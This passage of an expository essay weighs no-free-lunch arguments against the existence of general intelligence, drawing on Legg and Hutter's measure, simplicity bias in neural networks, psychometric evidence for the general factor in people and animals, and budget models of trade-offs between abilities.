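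Yudkowsky's own answer begins with coin flips. Suppose we don't know how biased a coin is. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that the next flip will be heads as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), where *M* is the number of heads so far and *N* the number of tails. After four heads and no tails, it gives heads a probability of 5/6. There is no free lunch here either, because the probabilities of all possible sequences must add up to 1, so a rule that gives some sequences more probability has to give others less.

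But a method can gain a lot in some cases while losing only a little in others. Ten coin flips can produce 1,024 sequences, and someone who always predicts 50–50 gives each of them a probability of 1/1,024. Laplace's rule gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/11, which is 93 times higher. In exchange, it gives lower probabilities to sequences with a more even mix of heads and tails. The largest drop is for sequences with five of each, which get 1/2,772 apiece, 2.7 times lower than under the 50–50 rule. Laplace's rule does worse on 912 sequences and better on only 112, but it is a much better rule in a world that contains biased coins.

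Wolpert and Macready consider a similar possibility for search, in which one algorithm beats another by a wide margin on a few problems and loses slightly on many, so their average performance is equal. Equal averages therefore don't mean that every large gain comes with a large loss. A mind's many small losses could also fall on problems that never arise.

Yudkowsky then ranks methods of prediction by how many structured worlds they can handle. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can also learn to predict a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person can notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule can't do. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every pattern a computer program could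 generate and favours shorter programs, is more general still.

Chollet also argued that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, and doubted that a newborn human brain could learn to control an octopus's body. Yudkowsky replies that a specialised starting point need not prevent learning. For example, if Laplace's rule started with counts of 72 heads and 26 tails, its first estimate of the chance of heads would be 0.73. That would be badly wrong for the coin that lands heads 7% of the time, but after a thousand flips the estimate would be down to about 0.13. Whether the part of the brain that controls movement can adapt like this is an empirical question, as Yudkowsky says, and the theorem doesn't settle it.

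Yudkowsky is right about the theorem, but his ranking doesn't tell us how high a real machine could rank, since he admits that Solomonoff induction is "utterly intractable". Chollet also argued, without relying on the theorem, that every intelligent system we know of is highly specialised. That was a fair description of AI in 2017, but it describes AI much less well now, as Hoel concedes in a later note about agents that do well at multiple tasks.

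### Giving simple worlds more weight

If counting all problems equally is the wrong way to measure intelligence, something has to replace it. One candidate is the measure by Legg and Hutter that Hoel cites. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they picture an agent that acts in an environment and receives rewards from it, and they define the agent's intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

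Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate. The agent's expected total reward in that environment is *V*(π, μ), which is at most 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. A 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8, and a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024. Suppose an agent's expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in the 3-bit environment but falls from 1 to 0 in the 10-bit one. The agent's score still goes up, because the weighted gain is about thirteen times the weighted loss.

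Legg and Hutter could not weight environments equally, because there are infinitely many of them. They gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 would say 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, so these tests already reward a preference for simplicity.

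Hoel weights all problems equally in inferring that people would score low on this measure, which was designed to avoid equal weighting. People may still score low, because a simple environment can be alien to us, but the number of problems we would fail doesn't determine the score. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because there is no general way to compute Kolmogorov complexity.

The weighting is an assumption, and some reject it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) doesn't accept Occam's razor as a justification for the measure. Logic alone doesn't require us to expect simple worlds. The better reason to expect them would be that the data we observe are simple.

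Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They began with the version of the theorem that applies to learning, which says that every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen examples right, averaged over every way of sorting examples into two classes. Nearly all of those ways of sorting are noise. The chance that a random string of bits can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter is below one in 500,000. Most of the real datasets that Goldblum and colleagues tested were far more compressible than that.

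Goldblum and colleagues also tested a learner on problems for which it was badly suited. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and online clicks, turned each column into a pixel, and trained small networks designed for images. Neighbouring pixels were no more related than neighbouring columns in a spreadsheet, but the networks still performed well. The researchers attribute nearly all of this success to the networks' bias towards simple solutions. The language model GPT-3 showed a similar bias, giving exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences generated by more complicated formulas. Even untrained language models were biased towards simple sequences.

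This meets Wolpert and Macready's demand that an algorithm incorporate knowledge of the world's structure. The knowledge can be as broad as "expect simple patterns", which helps with both aeroplanes and advertisements. Goldblum and colleagues go further and conclude that the theorems should play no part in discussions of how to build models. That seems too strong, since the theorems explain why a learner needs a preference like this. But they don't show that it needs a different one for each task.

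In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues combined two image networks, a small one that did better on small datasets and a larger one that did better on a big dataset. With a penalty that favoured the small network's answers, the combination did well on both. This counts against a strict opposition between doing well on small datasets and doing well on big ones, but not against the fixed-budget claim, because they had to train both networks.

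Some simple problems are hard even when simpler problems are more likely. Everitt and colleagues proved that some search algorithms outperform others under this assumption, provided there are enough points to search, but they were surprised to find that the advantage is small in one respect. Imagine a million points that all have the value 0, except for one with the value 1. This problem is simple to describe, since about 20 bits are enough to state where the 1 is. But finding a 0 gives almost no information about where to look next, and if the 1 is equally likely to be anywhere, every algorithm needs about 500,000 checks on average.

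Such problems are simple, so they keep a noticeable share of the weight. Everitt and colleagues showed that the expected number of checks therefore grows in proportion to the number of points, whatever the strategy. They warn against reading this too pessimistically, because the guaranteed minimum can be tiny. For an algorithm that takes 100 bits to describe, it is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰ checks per point in one version of the proof, or roughly one check in a space of 10³⁰ points.

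Guessing a truly random password is a problem of this kind. A superintelligence restricted to guessing would need as many guesses as anyone else. This is a limit on intelligence, but it doesn't show that abilities oppose one another, because becoming worse at chemistry wouldn't make the superintelligence better at guessing passwords.

### What could support Hoel's principle instead

Without the theorem, Hoel's principle needs another reason why a gain on one real task must mean a loss on another. In the example with two points, the conflict between 01 and 10 arises because the algorithm has no information about which problem it has been given. If a light came on whenever the problem was 10, one algorithm could check point 1 when the light was on and point 2 when it was off, and succeed on both.

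Most human tasks come with a cue that shows which task it is. A person who sits down at a chessboard knows that she isn't about to cook dinner, so a method that works in chess need not hurt her cooking. When a mind can tell two tasks apart, the ignorance that the theorem assumes can't make them conflict. Any conflict must have another source, most plausibly limited memory, time or energy, and how much it reduces performance depends on the mind.

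*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* is closer to Hoel's side than most replies to the theorems are. It calls the theorems uninteresting as they stand, since nobody needs a mind that performs well in literally all environments, but suggests that a more restrictive theorem might be true. In its example, a mind's power is the product of its scores, each from 0 to 100, for social, spatial and scientific intelligence. Minds scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) have powers of 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so if all three are equally hard to build, the most specialised is the best one to build.

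Connecting specialists might not help. In the example, (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) work so differently that most of their ability is lost in translating between them, and joining them yields only (21, 21, 5). The result has a power of 2,205, less than either specialist had alone.

If real minds had resource requirements like these, something close to Hoel's principle would hold in practice. But these requirements are assumed. If (50, 50, 50) took the same resources as (100, 5, 5), the generalist would have fifty times the specialist's power. No theorem establishes the real requirements, so we have to measure them in actual minds and machines. The same post also maintains that general intelligence is possible.

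### LeCun, Hassabis and the case for specialisation

LeCun also appealed to mathematics in his dispute with Hassabis over general intelligence. In podcast remarks quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he called human generality "simply an illusion". He said that we seem general to ourselves because we can apprehend only the problems we can think of, and that there are "lots of mathematical arguments for this".

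There are many problems that people can't imagine, and some of them may matter. A chimpanzee can't conceive of the problem of making a vaccine, though it would benefit from one. This suggests that minds could be more general than ours, much as ours are more general than a chimpanzee's.

How general a mind is depends on how much it can learn with the time and memory it has. Hassabis's defence of brains as general, which Elon Musk endorsed, relies instead on what they could learn with enough time, memory and data. That standard is too weak, because a home computer from the 1980s could also run any program with unlimited time and memory, and nobody would call it a general intelligence.

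Goldfeder and colleagues make this objection too. They point out that people can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems, but the same would be true of a superintelligence. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, a number with more than 300 digits. No physical system could store more than a tiny fraction of them, and nearly all of them have no pattern to learn. We therefore can't judge whether one mind is much more general than another by the fraction of possible problems it can handle.

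The same paper uses the no-free-lunch theorem to dismiss definitions of general intelligence that cover anything computable, and it lists Legg and Hutter's among the infeasible ones. The objection is fair against anyone who promises high performance on every computable task, but less fair against Legg and Hutter. Their formula gives some environments more weight than others, and it scores agents on a scale, which can be useful even if no agent reaches the top.

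Goldfeder and colleagues' other mathematical argument is that classical planning problems are intractable in the worst case, and a specialist can avoid the worst cases by restricting the situations it handles. They acknowledge that this doesn't make planning impossible in practice. It is a good reason not to expect a planner that works everywhere, but people don't plan well everywhere either.

"Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", the proposed replacement for general intelligence, is surprisingly broad, since it would also be able to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. It would be measured by how quickly it acquires new skills. But no-free-lunch theorems apply to learners too, so no system can learn faster than every other across all possible tasks. The proposal avoids this problem by limiting the new tasks to those that have utility, with the definition of utility left to others. Defenders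 of general intelligence can avoid the problem in the same way, by limiting their claim to tasks that matter.

Their case for specialisation therefore depends on limited resources. They expect an AI that must both predict protein structures and fold laundry to do worse on proteins than a system devoted to them, and they cite AlphaFold, which succeeded with a design built for that one job. This is plausible when both systems have the same budget. But they allow an exception for a system that sends each task to the right specialised part within it, and they favour combining specialists into larger systems where necessary. Such a system could be superhuman at both tasks, so their argument is mostly about how to build a broadly capable system.

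They also point out that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, plays poorly compared with the best programs, and that it is no longer hard to write a program far better than him. They offer this as evidence that human intelligence is not general. It also shows that people are far from the best possible play at chess.

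## The evidence that abilities correlate positively in people and animals

We have to measure abilities to learn how they relate to one another in actual minds, because no theorem settles the question. Psychologists began measuring them in people more than a century ago, and one of the first ideas they tested was the compensation claim, that strength in one ability goes with weakness in others.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike concluded that mental abilities generally correlate positively rather than compensate for one another, and nearly all the later evidence from people supports him. Ralph Waldo Emerson had expressed the opposite view in his 1841 essay *Compensation*, writing that "for every grain of wit there is a grain of folly", and some early measurements seemed to support it. In 1901 W. C. Bagley reported that, among 110 schoolchildren, the brighter pupils and those with the fastest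 reactions generally had worse motor ability, but motor ability is at most partly cognitive.

Even though abilities correlate positively, it's easy to see why people believed that strength in one comes with weakness in another. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, someone who beats 98% of people at the first will typically beat about 84% at the second. She is good at both, but the second looks like a weakness next to the first.

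Selection can also make abilities seem to oppose one another. Among the five test-takers in the opening section, memory and vocabulary correlated at 0.8. If a college admits anyone whose two scores add up to at least 7, it gets Cleo, Dan and Eve, and the correlation among those three is only 0.5. If Eve then leaves for a more selective college, only Cleo and Dan remain, and the one with the better memory has the worse vocabulary. Two students are too few to establish a pattern, but the same thing happens in large groups. When everyone in a group was admitted with about the same total score, those who are stronger in one ability have to be weaker in another.

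### Spearman's schoolchildren

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman tested 123 people to see whether those with sharper senses were also more intelligent. At a village school, he measured the smallest difference each of the 24 oldest children could detect between two tones, two shades and two weights. He had no intelligence test, so he used the teacher's ranking of their cleverness and two rankings by children. The two oldest children each ranked the group's common sense outside school, with no chance to confer. The nine correlations between the three senses and the three rankings were all positive and averaged 0.38.

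In Spearman's next group, 36 younger children from the same school, the ability to tell tones apart correlated at −0.25 with their teacher's opinion of their intelligence, which looked like compensation. But older children were better at telling tones apart, and the teacher tended to rate younger ones as brighter, although Spearman had asked for ratings that ignored age. After he corrected for age and measurement error, the correlation was 0.41. He didn't trust this figure much either, since the sample was small and the testing was crude, but he thought the change showed how an irrelevant factor can reverse a result.

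Spearman's best data came from a preparatory school whose pupils mostly went on to Harrow. He had their examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics, which he adjusted for age, and rankings of their musical talent. "English" covered all lessons taught in English, including history and geography. He tested 33 boys on pitch and based his main results on the 22 who took music lessons, so that differences in musical training would not distort the comparison. All 15 correlations among the six abilities were positive, ranging from 0.40 between pitch and musical talent to 0.83 between classics and French.

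Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share one fundamental function, or group of functions. He also claimed that what the senses have in common is identical to what the different kinds of intelligence have in common. This claim depended on a correction for measurement error, which divides the observed correlation between two things by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, meaning how well repeated measurements of each thing correlate.

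He demonstrated the correction with a shooting match. A man and a woman each fired repeatedly at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at 0.52, while his rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and hers at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36, which is also about 0.52, gives a corrected correlation of about 1, as it should be when both are aiming at the same bands.

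For the village children the same formula gave 1.01, which is impossible for a true correlation, and a second method brought the average back to 1.00. This result was partly luck, because the formula used the average correlation among the three senses, 0.25, which was a very rough estimate from 24 children. If that average had been 0.35, the formula would have given 0.87. Spearman's finding that the correlations were positive has held up much better than his finding of a perfect correlation.

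Spearman's results also conflicted with a larger study at Columbia University, where Clark Wissler's laboratory tests had an average correlation of only 0.06 with students' college marks. Spearman replied that university students have already been selected for ability, which shrinks correlations, as it did at the college that admitted Cleo, Dan and Eve. He also thought the testing was absurd. Columbia examined students three at a time and gave each of them 22 tests in 45 minutes, during which the examiner was also supposed to write down the shape of the student's nose, ears and lips. Hurried tests give unreliable scores, which lowers correlations. Spearman's reply is convincing about Columbia, but anyone who applies it too freely can explain away every low correlation.

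### How a general factor comes out of a table

These are the correlations between four of the abilities at the preparatory school:

| | Classics | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| English | 0.78 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – |

If two abilities correlate only because both reflect one common factor, the correlation between them equals the first ability's correlation with the factor multiplied by the second's. If *c*, *e* and *m* are the correlations of classics, English and mathematics with the factor, then *ce* = 0.78, *cm* = 0.70 and *em* = 0.64. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives *c*² = 0.85, so *c* is 0.92, which makes *e* 0.84 and *m* 0.76.

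Pitch provides a check, because we can work out its correlation with the factor in three ways. Dividing 0.66 by 0.92 gives about 0.71, and the same calculation with English and mathematics gives 0.64 and 0.59. The three answers would be identical if one factor explained all the correlations. They are fairly close, so we can take their average, 0.65. The factor then predicts a correlation of 0.60 between classics and pitch, and the remaining 0.06 of the actual 0.66 is called a residual correlation. The residual between mathematics and pitch is −0.04, so two abilities can correlate positively and still have a slightly negative residual. Statistical software does much the same with bigger tables, finding the values that leave the smallest residuals overall.

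Squaring an ability's correlation with the factor gives the share of the variance (the differences between the boys) that the factor accounts for. That share is 85% for classics and 42% for pitch, and it averages 64% across the four abilities.

If all the correlations between tests are positive, the first factor must mathematically correlate positively with every test. Finding a general factor therefore adds no evidence that the correlations are positive, though its size shows how strong they are. Some methods also hide the general factor. The psychologist Arthur Jensen (1992) points out that Louis Thurstone's method spreads it among the other factors when it forces the factors to be uncorrelated.

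The general factor is smaller in modern test batteries than in Spearman's data on schoolboys. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, estimate that it typically accounts for around 40% of the variance in test performance, and other estimates are closer to 50%. About 2,450 Americans took the third edition of the Wechsler adult intelligence test to set its norms. Its thirteen subtests include vocabulary, mental arithmetic and arranging coloured blocks, and all 78 correlations among them are positive, with an average of about 0.5.

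When two tests correlate at 0.5, many people still score unevenly on them. Of every 100 people who score above average on one test, about 67 will score above average on the other and 33 below. If the compensation claim were true, fewer than 50 would score above average on the other.

### How far the pattern extends

Spearman tested only a few English schoolchildren, so the pattern might have been peculiar to them. The American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of data on human abilities and published the results in 1993. Burkart and colleagues credit that work with making the general factor, *g*, widely accepted. In Carroll's model, narrow abilities such as memory span belong to broader ones, and *g* sits above these. Bryan (2020) considers this three-layered model only an approximation, but one that fits human cognition better than *g* alone. The broad abilities and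 the peculiarities of each test together account for more than half of the variance.

Different sets of tests can also produce nearly the same general factor. In *Just one g* (2004), Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared the general factors from three test batteries, which separate groups of psychologists had put together and the same 436 adults had taken. The factors correlated at 0.99 or higher after removing measurement error, though a person's actual scores on two batteries would agree less closely. The result is still remarkable because the mathematics doesn't require it. Jensen likewise calls the stability of *g* across batteries an empirical fact.

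In 2019 Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham looked for the general factor outside the West. They collected 97 sets of test scores from 31 countries, covering more than 50,000 people, and found a single general factor in 94 of them. On average, the first factor accounted for 46% of the variance. So the pattern is not unique to Western cultures. Schooling might still contribute to it, since the countries in the study also have schools.

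Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, by contrast, holds that people have several relatively independent intelligences. Gardner proposed the theory in 1983, and his list eventually grew to eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal, intrapersonal and naturalistic. Bodily-kinaesthetic intelligence is skill in controlling one's body, intrapersonal intelligence is understanding oneself, and naturalistic intelligence is recognising and classifying things in nature. If these intelligences are independent, a person's score on one should only weakly predict her scores on the others.

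Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences in 2006 by giving 200 people two tests for each of his eight intelligences. The linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests all correlated substantially with a general factor. The correlation was weaker for the musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests, which also depend on the senses, motor skill or personality.

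Gardner objected that many of the tests relied on language and logic regardless of what they were meant to measure. The objection has some merit, because a written test of how well people understand others is partly a reading test, and that alone could produce a positive correlation with vocabulary. But to confirm it, researchers would need to build better tests of the eight intelligences and show that the scores don't correlate. The evidence fits Gardner's theory best for music and movement, where the correlations are weaker, but even there it doesn't suggest that greater musical talent goes with worse reasoning.

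### Doubts about the human evidence

J. P. Guilford made the most determined search for independent abilities. He thought intelligence had 120 separate components, later 150, and spent decades designing tests to isolate them. In 1964 he reported that about 17% of some 7,000 correlations between tests of intellectual ability were between −0.10 and 0.10, which he counted as practically zero. If he was right, many pairs of tests are exceptions to the positive manifold.

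George Alliger reexamined Guilford's evidence in 1988 and argued that the near-zero correlations were due in large part to Guilford's methods. Many participants were trainees for military flying, whom the armed forces had already selected for ability, and many of the tests were short and unreliable. Both problems shrink correlations. Even without correction, Guilford's correlations were mostly positive, although he had spent decades designing tests to be independent. If they had been scattered around zero, about as many would have been below −0.10 as above 0.10.

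Jensen wrote that he had yet to find a genuine negative correlation between cognitive tests that either replicated or couldn't be explained by chance and selection. He was a committed defender of *g*, so a sceptic might want independent evidence. But a single negative correlation that reliably appeared in an ordinary sample would be enough to contradict him, and many psychologists would have been eager to publish one.

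Another doubt is that the correlations come partly from how psychologists choose tests. Someone assembling an intelligence test has a reason to drop a subtest that doesn't correlate with the others, since it seems to measure something else. After enough rounds of this, the remaining subtests are bound to correlate.

Choosing tests because they correlate can inflate the average correlation, and this is a fair criticism of evidence from a commercial test like Wechsler's. The criticism is weaker against Spearman, who chose pitch and weight because he was interested in the senses, and against Visser and her colleagues, who took their list of abilities from a theory that predicted independence. It is weakest against Guilford, who wanted low correlations. Test selection can't explain why researchers looking for independent abilities didn't find them.

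The choice of tests matters more for abilities that nobody measures. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of tamarin monkeys, describes the human finding as covering tasks "where a correct response can be objectively determined". That leaves out much of what people value in a mind, such as taste, wisdom and, in Hoel's example, the ability to tell a funny story. Test scores can't rule out that people with excellent taste tend to be poor at arithmetic, though nothing suggests that they are. The evidence refutes compensation among the many and varied abilities that psychologists have measured, and makes it less likely, but still possible, among other abilities.

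The correlations also get weaker as ability rises. *The g Factor*, a page by the blogger menghu on Jensen's book of that name, reports that *g* accounts for less of the variance in the upper half of the IQ distribution than in the lower half. The selection that shrank the correlations at Columbia can't fully explain this, because the two halves do not differ in the range or variance of their test scores.

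This part of the human evidence fits Hoel's view best. If the correlations keep shrinking as ability rises, they might vanish in minds well above the human range, or even turn negative. Spearman similarly found that correlations increased when people were practised at a task, but thought this might reverse at higher levels of training. However, psychologists have observed only a smaller positive correlation in the upper half than in the lower half, and it is still well above zero. Extending the trend beyond the cleverest people alive would be guesswork.

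All these correlations describe differences between people, so they don't measure how general any one person is, as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out. For the same reason, they don't show whether a person would have to give up one ability to improve another.

### Do animals show the same pattern?

Kevin Kelly's example of a squirrel that remembers thousands of acorns raised the possibility that strength in one ability usually comes with weakness in another among animals, even if it doesn't among people. This is plausible because, as Burkart and colleagues explain, natural selection can easily add a specialised mechanism for one recurring problem, such as a strong spatial memory for finding stored food, without improving the animal's other abilities. General cognitive processes may need more brain tissue, which uses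 a lot of energy, and they less reliably produce behaviour that helps the animal survive. If a mind consisted entirely of specialised mechanisms, its abilities needn't correlate.

When researchers compare groups of primates, those that do well on some tasks tend to do well on others. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* accepts this finding but warns that the correlations across species might be spurious. For example, a species that is calmer around people might do better on every test without being cleverer. The paper argues that researchers therefore need to compare individuals within one species, as psychologists do with people.

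Mice provide some of the best evidence of this kind. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reviews experiments in which Louis Matzel and colleagues gave mice five learning tasks. Performance correlated positively across all five, and the first factor accounted for 38–43% of the variance. Mice that did well on the tasks also tended to have better working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), as do people with high *g* scores. Most of the bird species that researchers had tested gave similar results, but song sparrows' scores produced two factors, possibly because the birds performed inconsistently from year to year.

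*General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, cites animal studies in which a general factor explained between 30% and 60% of the variance. The similarity to the human figure of about 40% is misleading, because the share depends partly on the number of tasks. Principal component analysis, a common way of extracting the first factor, gives that factor at least 20% of the variance across five tasks, and at least a third across three, even if the tasks are unrelated. Chance raises the share further in small samples. A 40% share corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.25 across five tasks, compared with about 0.35 across Wechsler's thirteen subtests.

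Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, avoided this problem by averaging the correlations themselves. The average of 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities was 0.185. They regard this as relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals, and argue that misusing methods that reduce many scores to one factor can mislead researchers. At that correlation, about 56 of every 100 animals above average on one task will be above average on another, compared with 67 for people. Compensation would put the number below 50, so the animal evidence still counts weakly against it.

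Poor measurement may be hiding a stronger relationship. If two tasks were so unreliable that animals' scores on different days correlated at only 0.4, Spearman's formula implies that a true correlation of 0.45 between the abilities would show up as 0.18, almost exactly the average in the meta-analysis. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (2023) notes that the reliability of the tasks in most animal studies is unknown, so a low correlation could mean either that two abilities are separate or that the tests are bad. Tasks that are too easy or too hard can also hide a relationship, because the animals' scores vary too little. According to *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, great apes score near the maximum on two standard tests of self-control, while spider monkeys, long-tailed macaques and brown capuchins all failed a third test completely.

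Other weaknesses push the correlations up. Hungry animals may work harder for food on every task, and bold ones may approach new apparatus sooner. *Individual differences in zebra finch cognition* found that performance on visual, structural and auditory learning seemed to rely on a common mechanism, but noted that this might be motivation rather than intelligence. The study of wild birds raises the possibility that the tasks in a battery all depend on one process, such as learning to associate a colour with food. Scores on those tasks would then correlate even if the animals had no general ability, as scores on five spelling tests would.

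*Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* notes reports of a general factor in mice, dogs, several primates and some birds, but questions whether the same mechanisms produce it in each species. Animals may rely more on learned associations in tasks where people work out rules. Flaim (2020) reviewed human and animal test batteries and found the animal results inconsistent, with some similarities to the human results.

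Burkart and colleagues acknowledge that a general factor in animals is not necessarily general intelligence, which they define in terms of reasoning and flexible behaviour. They propose further checks and say that studies of rodents increasingly pass them, while researchers have barely tried them on primates or birds. The journal published 28 commentaries on their article, some by critics who doubted that positive correlations were evidence of general intelligence. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* also found a common factor in dogs, but treats it as a statistical construct until somebody validates it. These criticisms are serious for explaining what causes the correlations, but matter less for the compensation claim, which predicts negative correlations whatever their cause.

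### The great apes

Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026) didn't find a human-like pattern of correlations between abilities in great apes, our closest relatives. For *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, they gave six tasks to 48 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans in ten sessions over a year and a half. Repeated testing let them check how stable each ape's performance was, which most animal studies can't do. Stable differences between individuals predicted performance better than temporary circumstances or the group an ape belonged to.

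They then added data from other tasks the same apes had done. Non-social tasks, such as reasoning about quantities, showed substantial positive correlations with one another. The social tasks, which included following a person's attention, did not correlate with the non-social tasks or even with one another. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, Manuel Bohn said that the clusters one would expect from a human perspective weren't there, and wondered how ape cognition is structured instead.

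On these tests, an ape's skill at following somebody's attention is therefore a poor predictor of its skill at reasoning. But the sample included only 48 apes. If two abilities show no correlation in a sample that small, the true correlation could still plausibly be anywhere from about −0.28 to 0.28, a range that includes the average for animals in general. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Great apes show mental differences that do not follow human rules*, the tasks' reliability also ranged from very low to acceptable, and the researchers concluded that one task, on reasoning about probabilities, was unsuitable for measuring individual differences. Bohn says that nobody has yet built tests specifically to assess the different parts of great ape cognition.

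Data from macaques suggest that the result for social tasks isn't just an accident of one group of apes. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* reports correlations of 0.03, 0.09 and 0.16 between three social tasks, which involved another individual's gaze, knowledge and goals. None was distinguishable from zero. Social cognition in other primates may consist of several separate skills, as we would expect from the specialised mechanisms that Burkart and colleagues describe, or the tests may still be too crude to detect what the skills share.

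Larger samples would help decide between these explanations, but there aren't many apes to test. *EVApeCognition*, a public collection of 18 years of experiments at a research centre in Leipzig, includes only 81 apes across 150 studies. Because 78 of them took part in more than one study, researchers can look for correlations between tasks that nobody planned to compare. So far, the correlations among social abilities in apes and macaques are too close to zero to resemble the human pattern, but they don't show the negative relationship that compensation requires.

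## What correlations between minds can show about trade-offs within one

Human abilities correlate positively across people, at about 0.5 on average in a modern test battery. In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, Kaura writes that these correlations "seem to contradict Hoel's concept of balanced, mutually opposed forms of intelligence". But Hoel's claim is about changes within one mind. In *superintelligence is a free lunch*, his essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, he says that altering a brain or network to help with its current problems "will necessarily decrease its capability of solving other types of problems".

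The five test-takers with fixed study hours showed that abilities can trade off within each mind and still rise together across minds. Whether we should expect this among real minds depends on how much those minds differ in their total resources, compared with how much they differ in how they divide them among abilities.

### Budgets and how minds divide them

Rich families tend to have both bigger houses and better cars than poor families, even though any family that spends more on its house has less left for its car. In 1986 the biologists van Noordwijk and de Jong published a model of the same situation in animals, which divide limited energy between traits such as growth and reproduction.

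In the model, each individual has a budget *R*, puts a share *p* of it into ability *X* and puts the rest into ability *Y*:

*X* = *pR*  and  *Y* = (1 − *p*)*R*

We can assume that budgets and shares are independent and that the average share is one half, so individuals with large budgets don't favour either ability on average.

The correlation between *X* and *Y* has the same sign as their covariance. For any two quantities, the covariance is a quarter of the variance of their sum minus a quarter of the variance of their difference. Here the sum is *R*. The difference is (2*p* − 1)*R*, which averages zero and has a variance of 4 var(*p*) × E(*R*²), where E(*R*²) is the average of the squared budgets. Therefore

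cov(*X*, *Y*) = ¼ var(*R*) − var(*p*) × E(*R*²)

The first term grows as individuals' budgets become more unequal, and the second grows as individuals differ more in how they divide them. Dividing the covariance by the sum of these two terms gives the correlation.

Suppose budgets average 100 and the shares have a standard deviation of 0.05, so most people put between 45% and 55% into *X*. The table compares a population whose budgets vary a lot with one whose budgets are nearly equal.

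| | Unequal budgets | Nearly equal budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of *R* | 20 | 5 |
| ¼ var(*R*) | 100 | 6.25 |
| var(*p*) × E(*R*²) | 0.0025 × 10,400 = 26 | 0.0025 × 10,025 = 25.1 |
| Correlation between *X* and *Y* | 74/126 = 0.59 | −18.8/31.3 = −0.60 |

Everyone in both populations faces the same trade-off, in which moving one unit of budget from *Y* to *X* raises *X* by one point and lowers *Y* by one point. Yet testing would show a strong positive correlation between *X* and *Y* in the first population and a strong negative one in the second. The correlation changes sign when the standard deviation of the budgets is about 10.

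The correlation also turns negative if people specialise more. If the first population keeps its unequal budgets but the standard deviation of the shares rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the correlation falls from 0.59 to −0.40. Two subjects could therefore correlate positively in a school where everyone follows the same timetable and negatively in one that lets pupils drop one of them, even if an hour of study were worth the same in both schools.

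The model can easily reproduce the human figure. With shares that vary by 0.05, a standard deviation of about 18 in the budgets gives a correlation of 0.5. But this is weak evidence that brains work this way, because nobody has measured *R* in a brain, or even established what it would consist of. Two abilities that share a cause and never compete for anything can also correlate at 0.5, so the correlation alone doesn't show whether abilities compete.

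### Opposition created by selection

The choice of whom to study can also produce a negative correlation between two abilities that don't compete. The college that admitted Cleo, Dan and Eve was a small example of this. We can also calculate the size of the effect in a large population.

If two abilities correlate at 0.5 and each has a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a variance of 3 and their difference has a variance of 1. When two abilities have equal variances, their correlation is the variance of their sum minus the variance of their difference, divided by the total of those two variances. Here that is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

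If we keep only the tenth of people with the highest sums, the variance of the sum falls from 3 to 0.507 because the remaining sums are fairly similar. The variance of the difference is still 1, because choosing people for a high total doesn't favour either kind of imbalance. The correlation becomes (0.507 − 1)/(0.507 + 1), or about −0.33. Keeping the top half instead would reduce it to about 0.04.

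People in the top tenth are, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the population mean at both abilities. But the better mathematicians among them tend to be the worse writers, so someone who meets only these people may conclude that mathematics makes people worse at writing.

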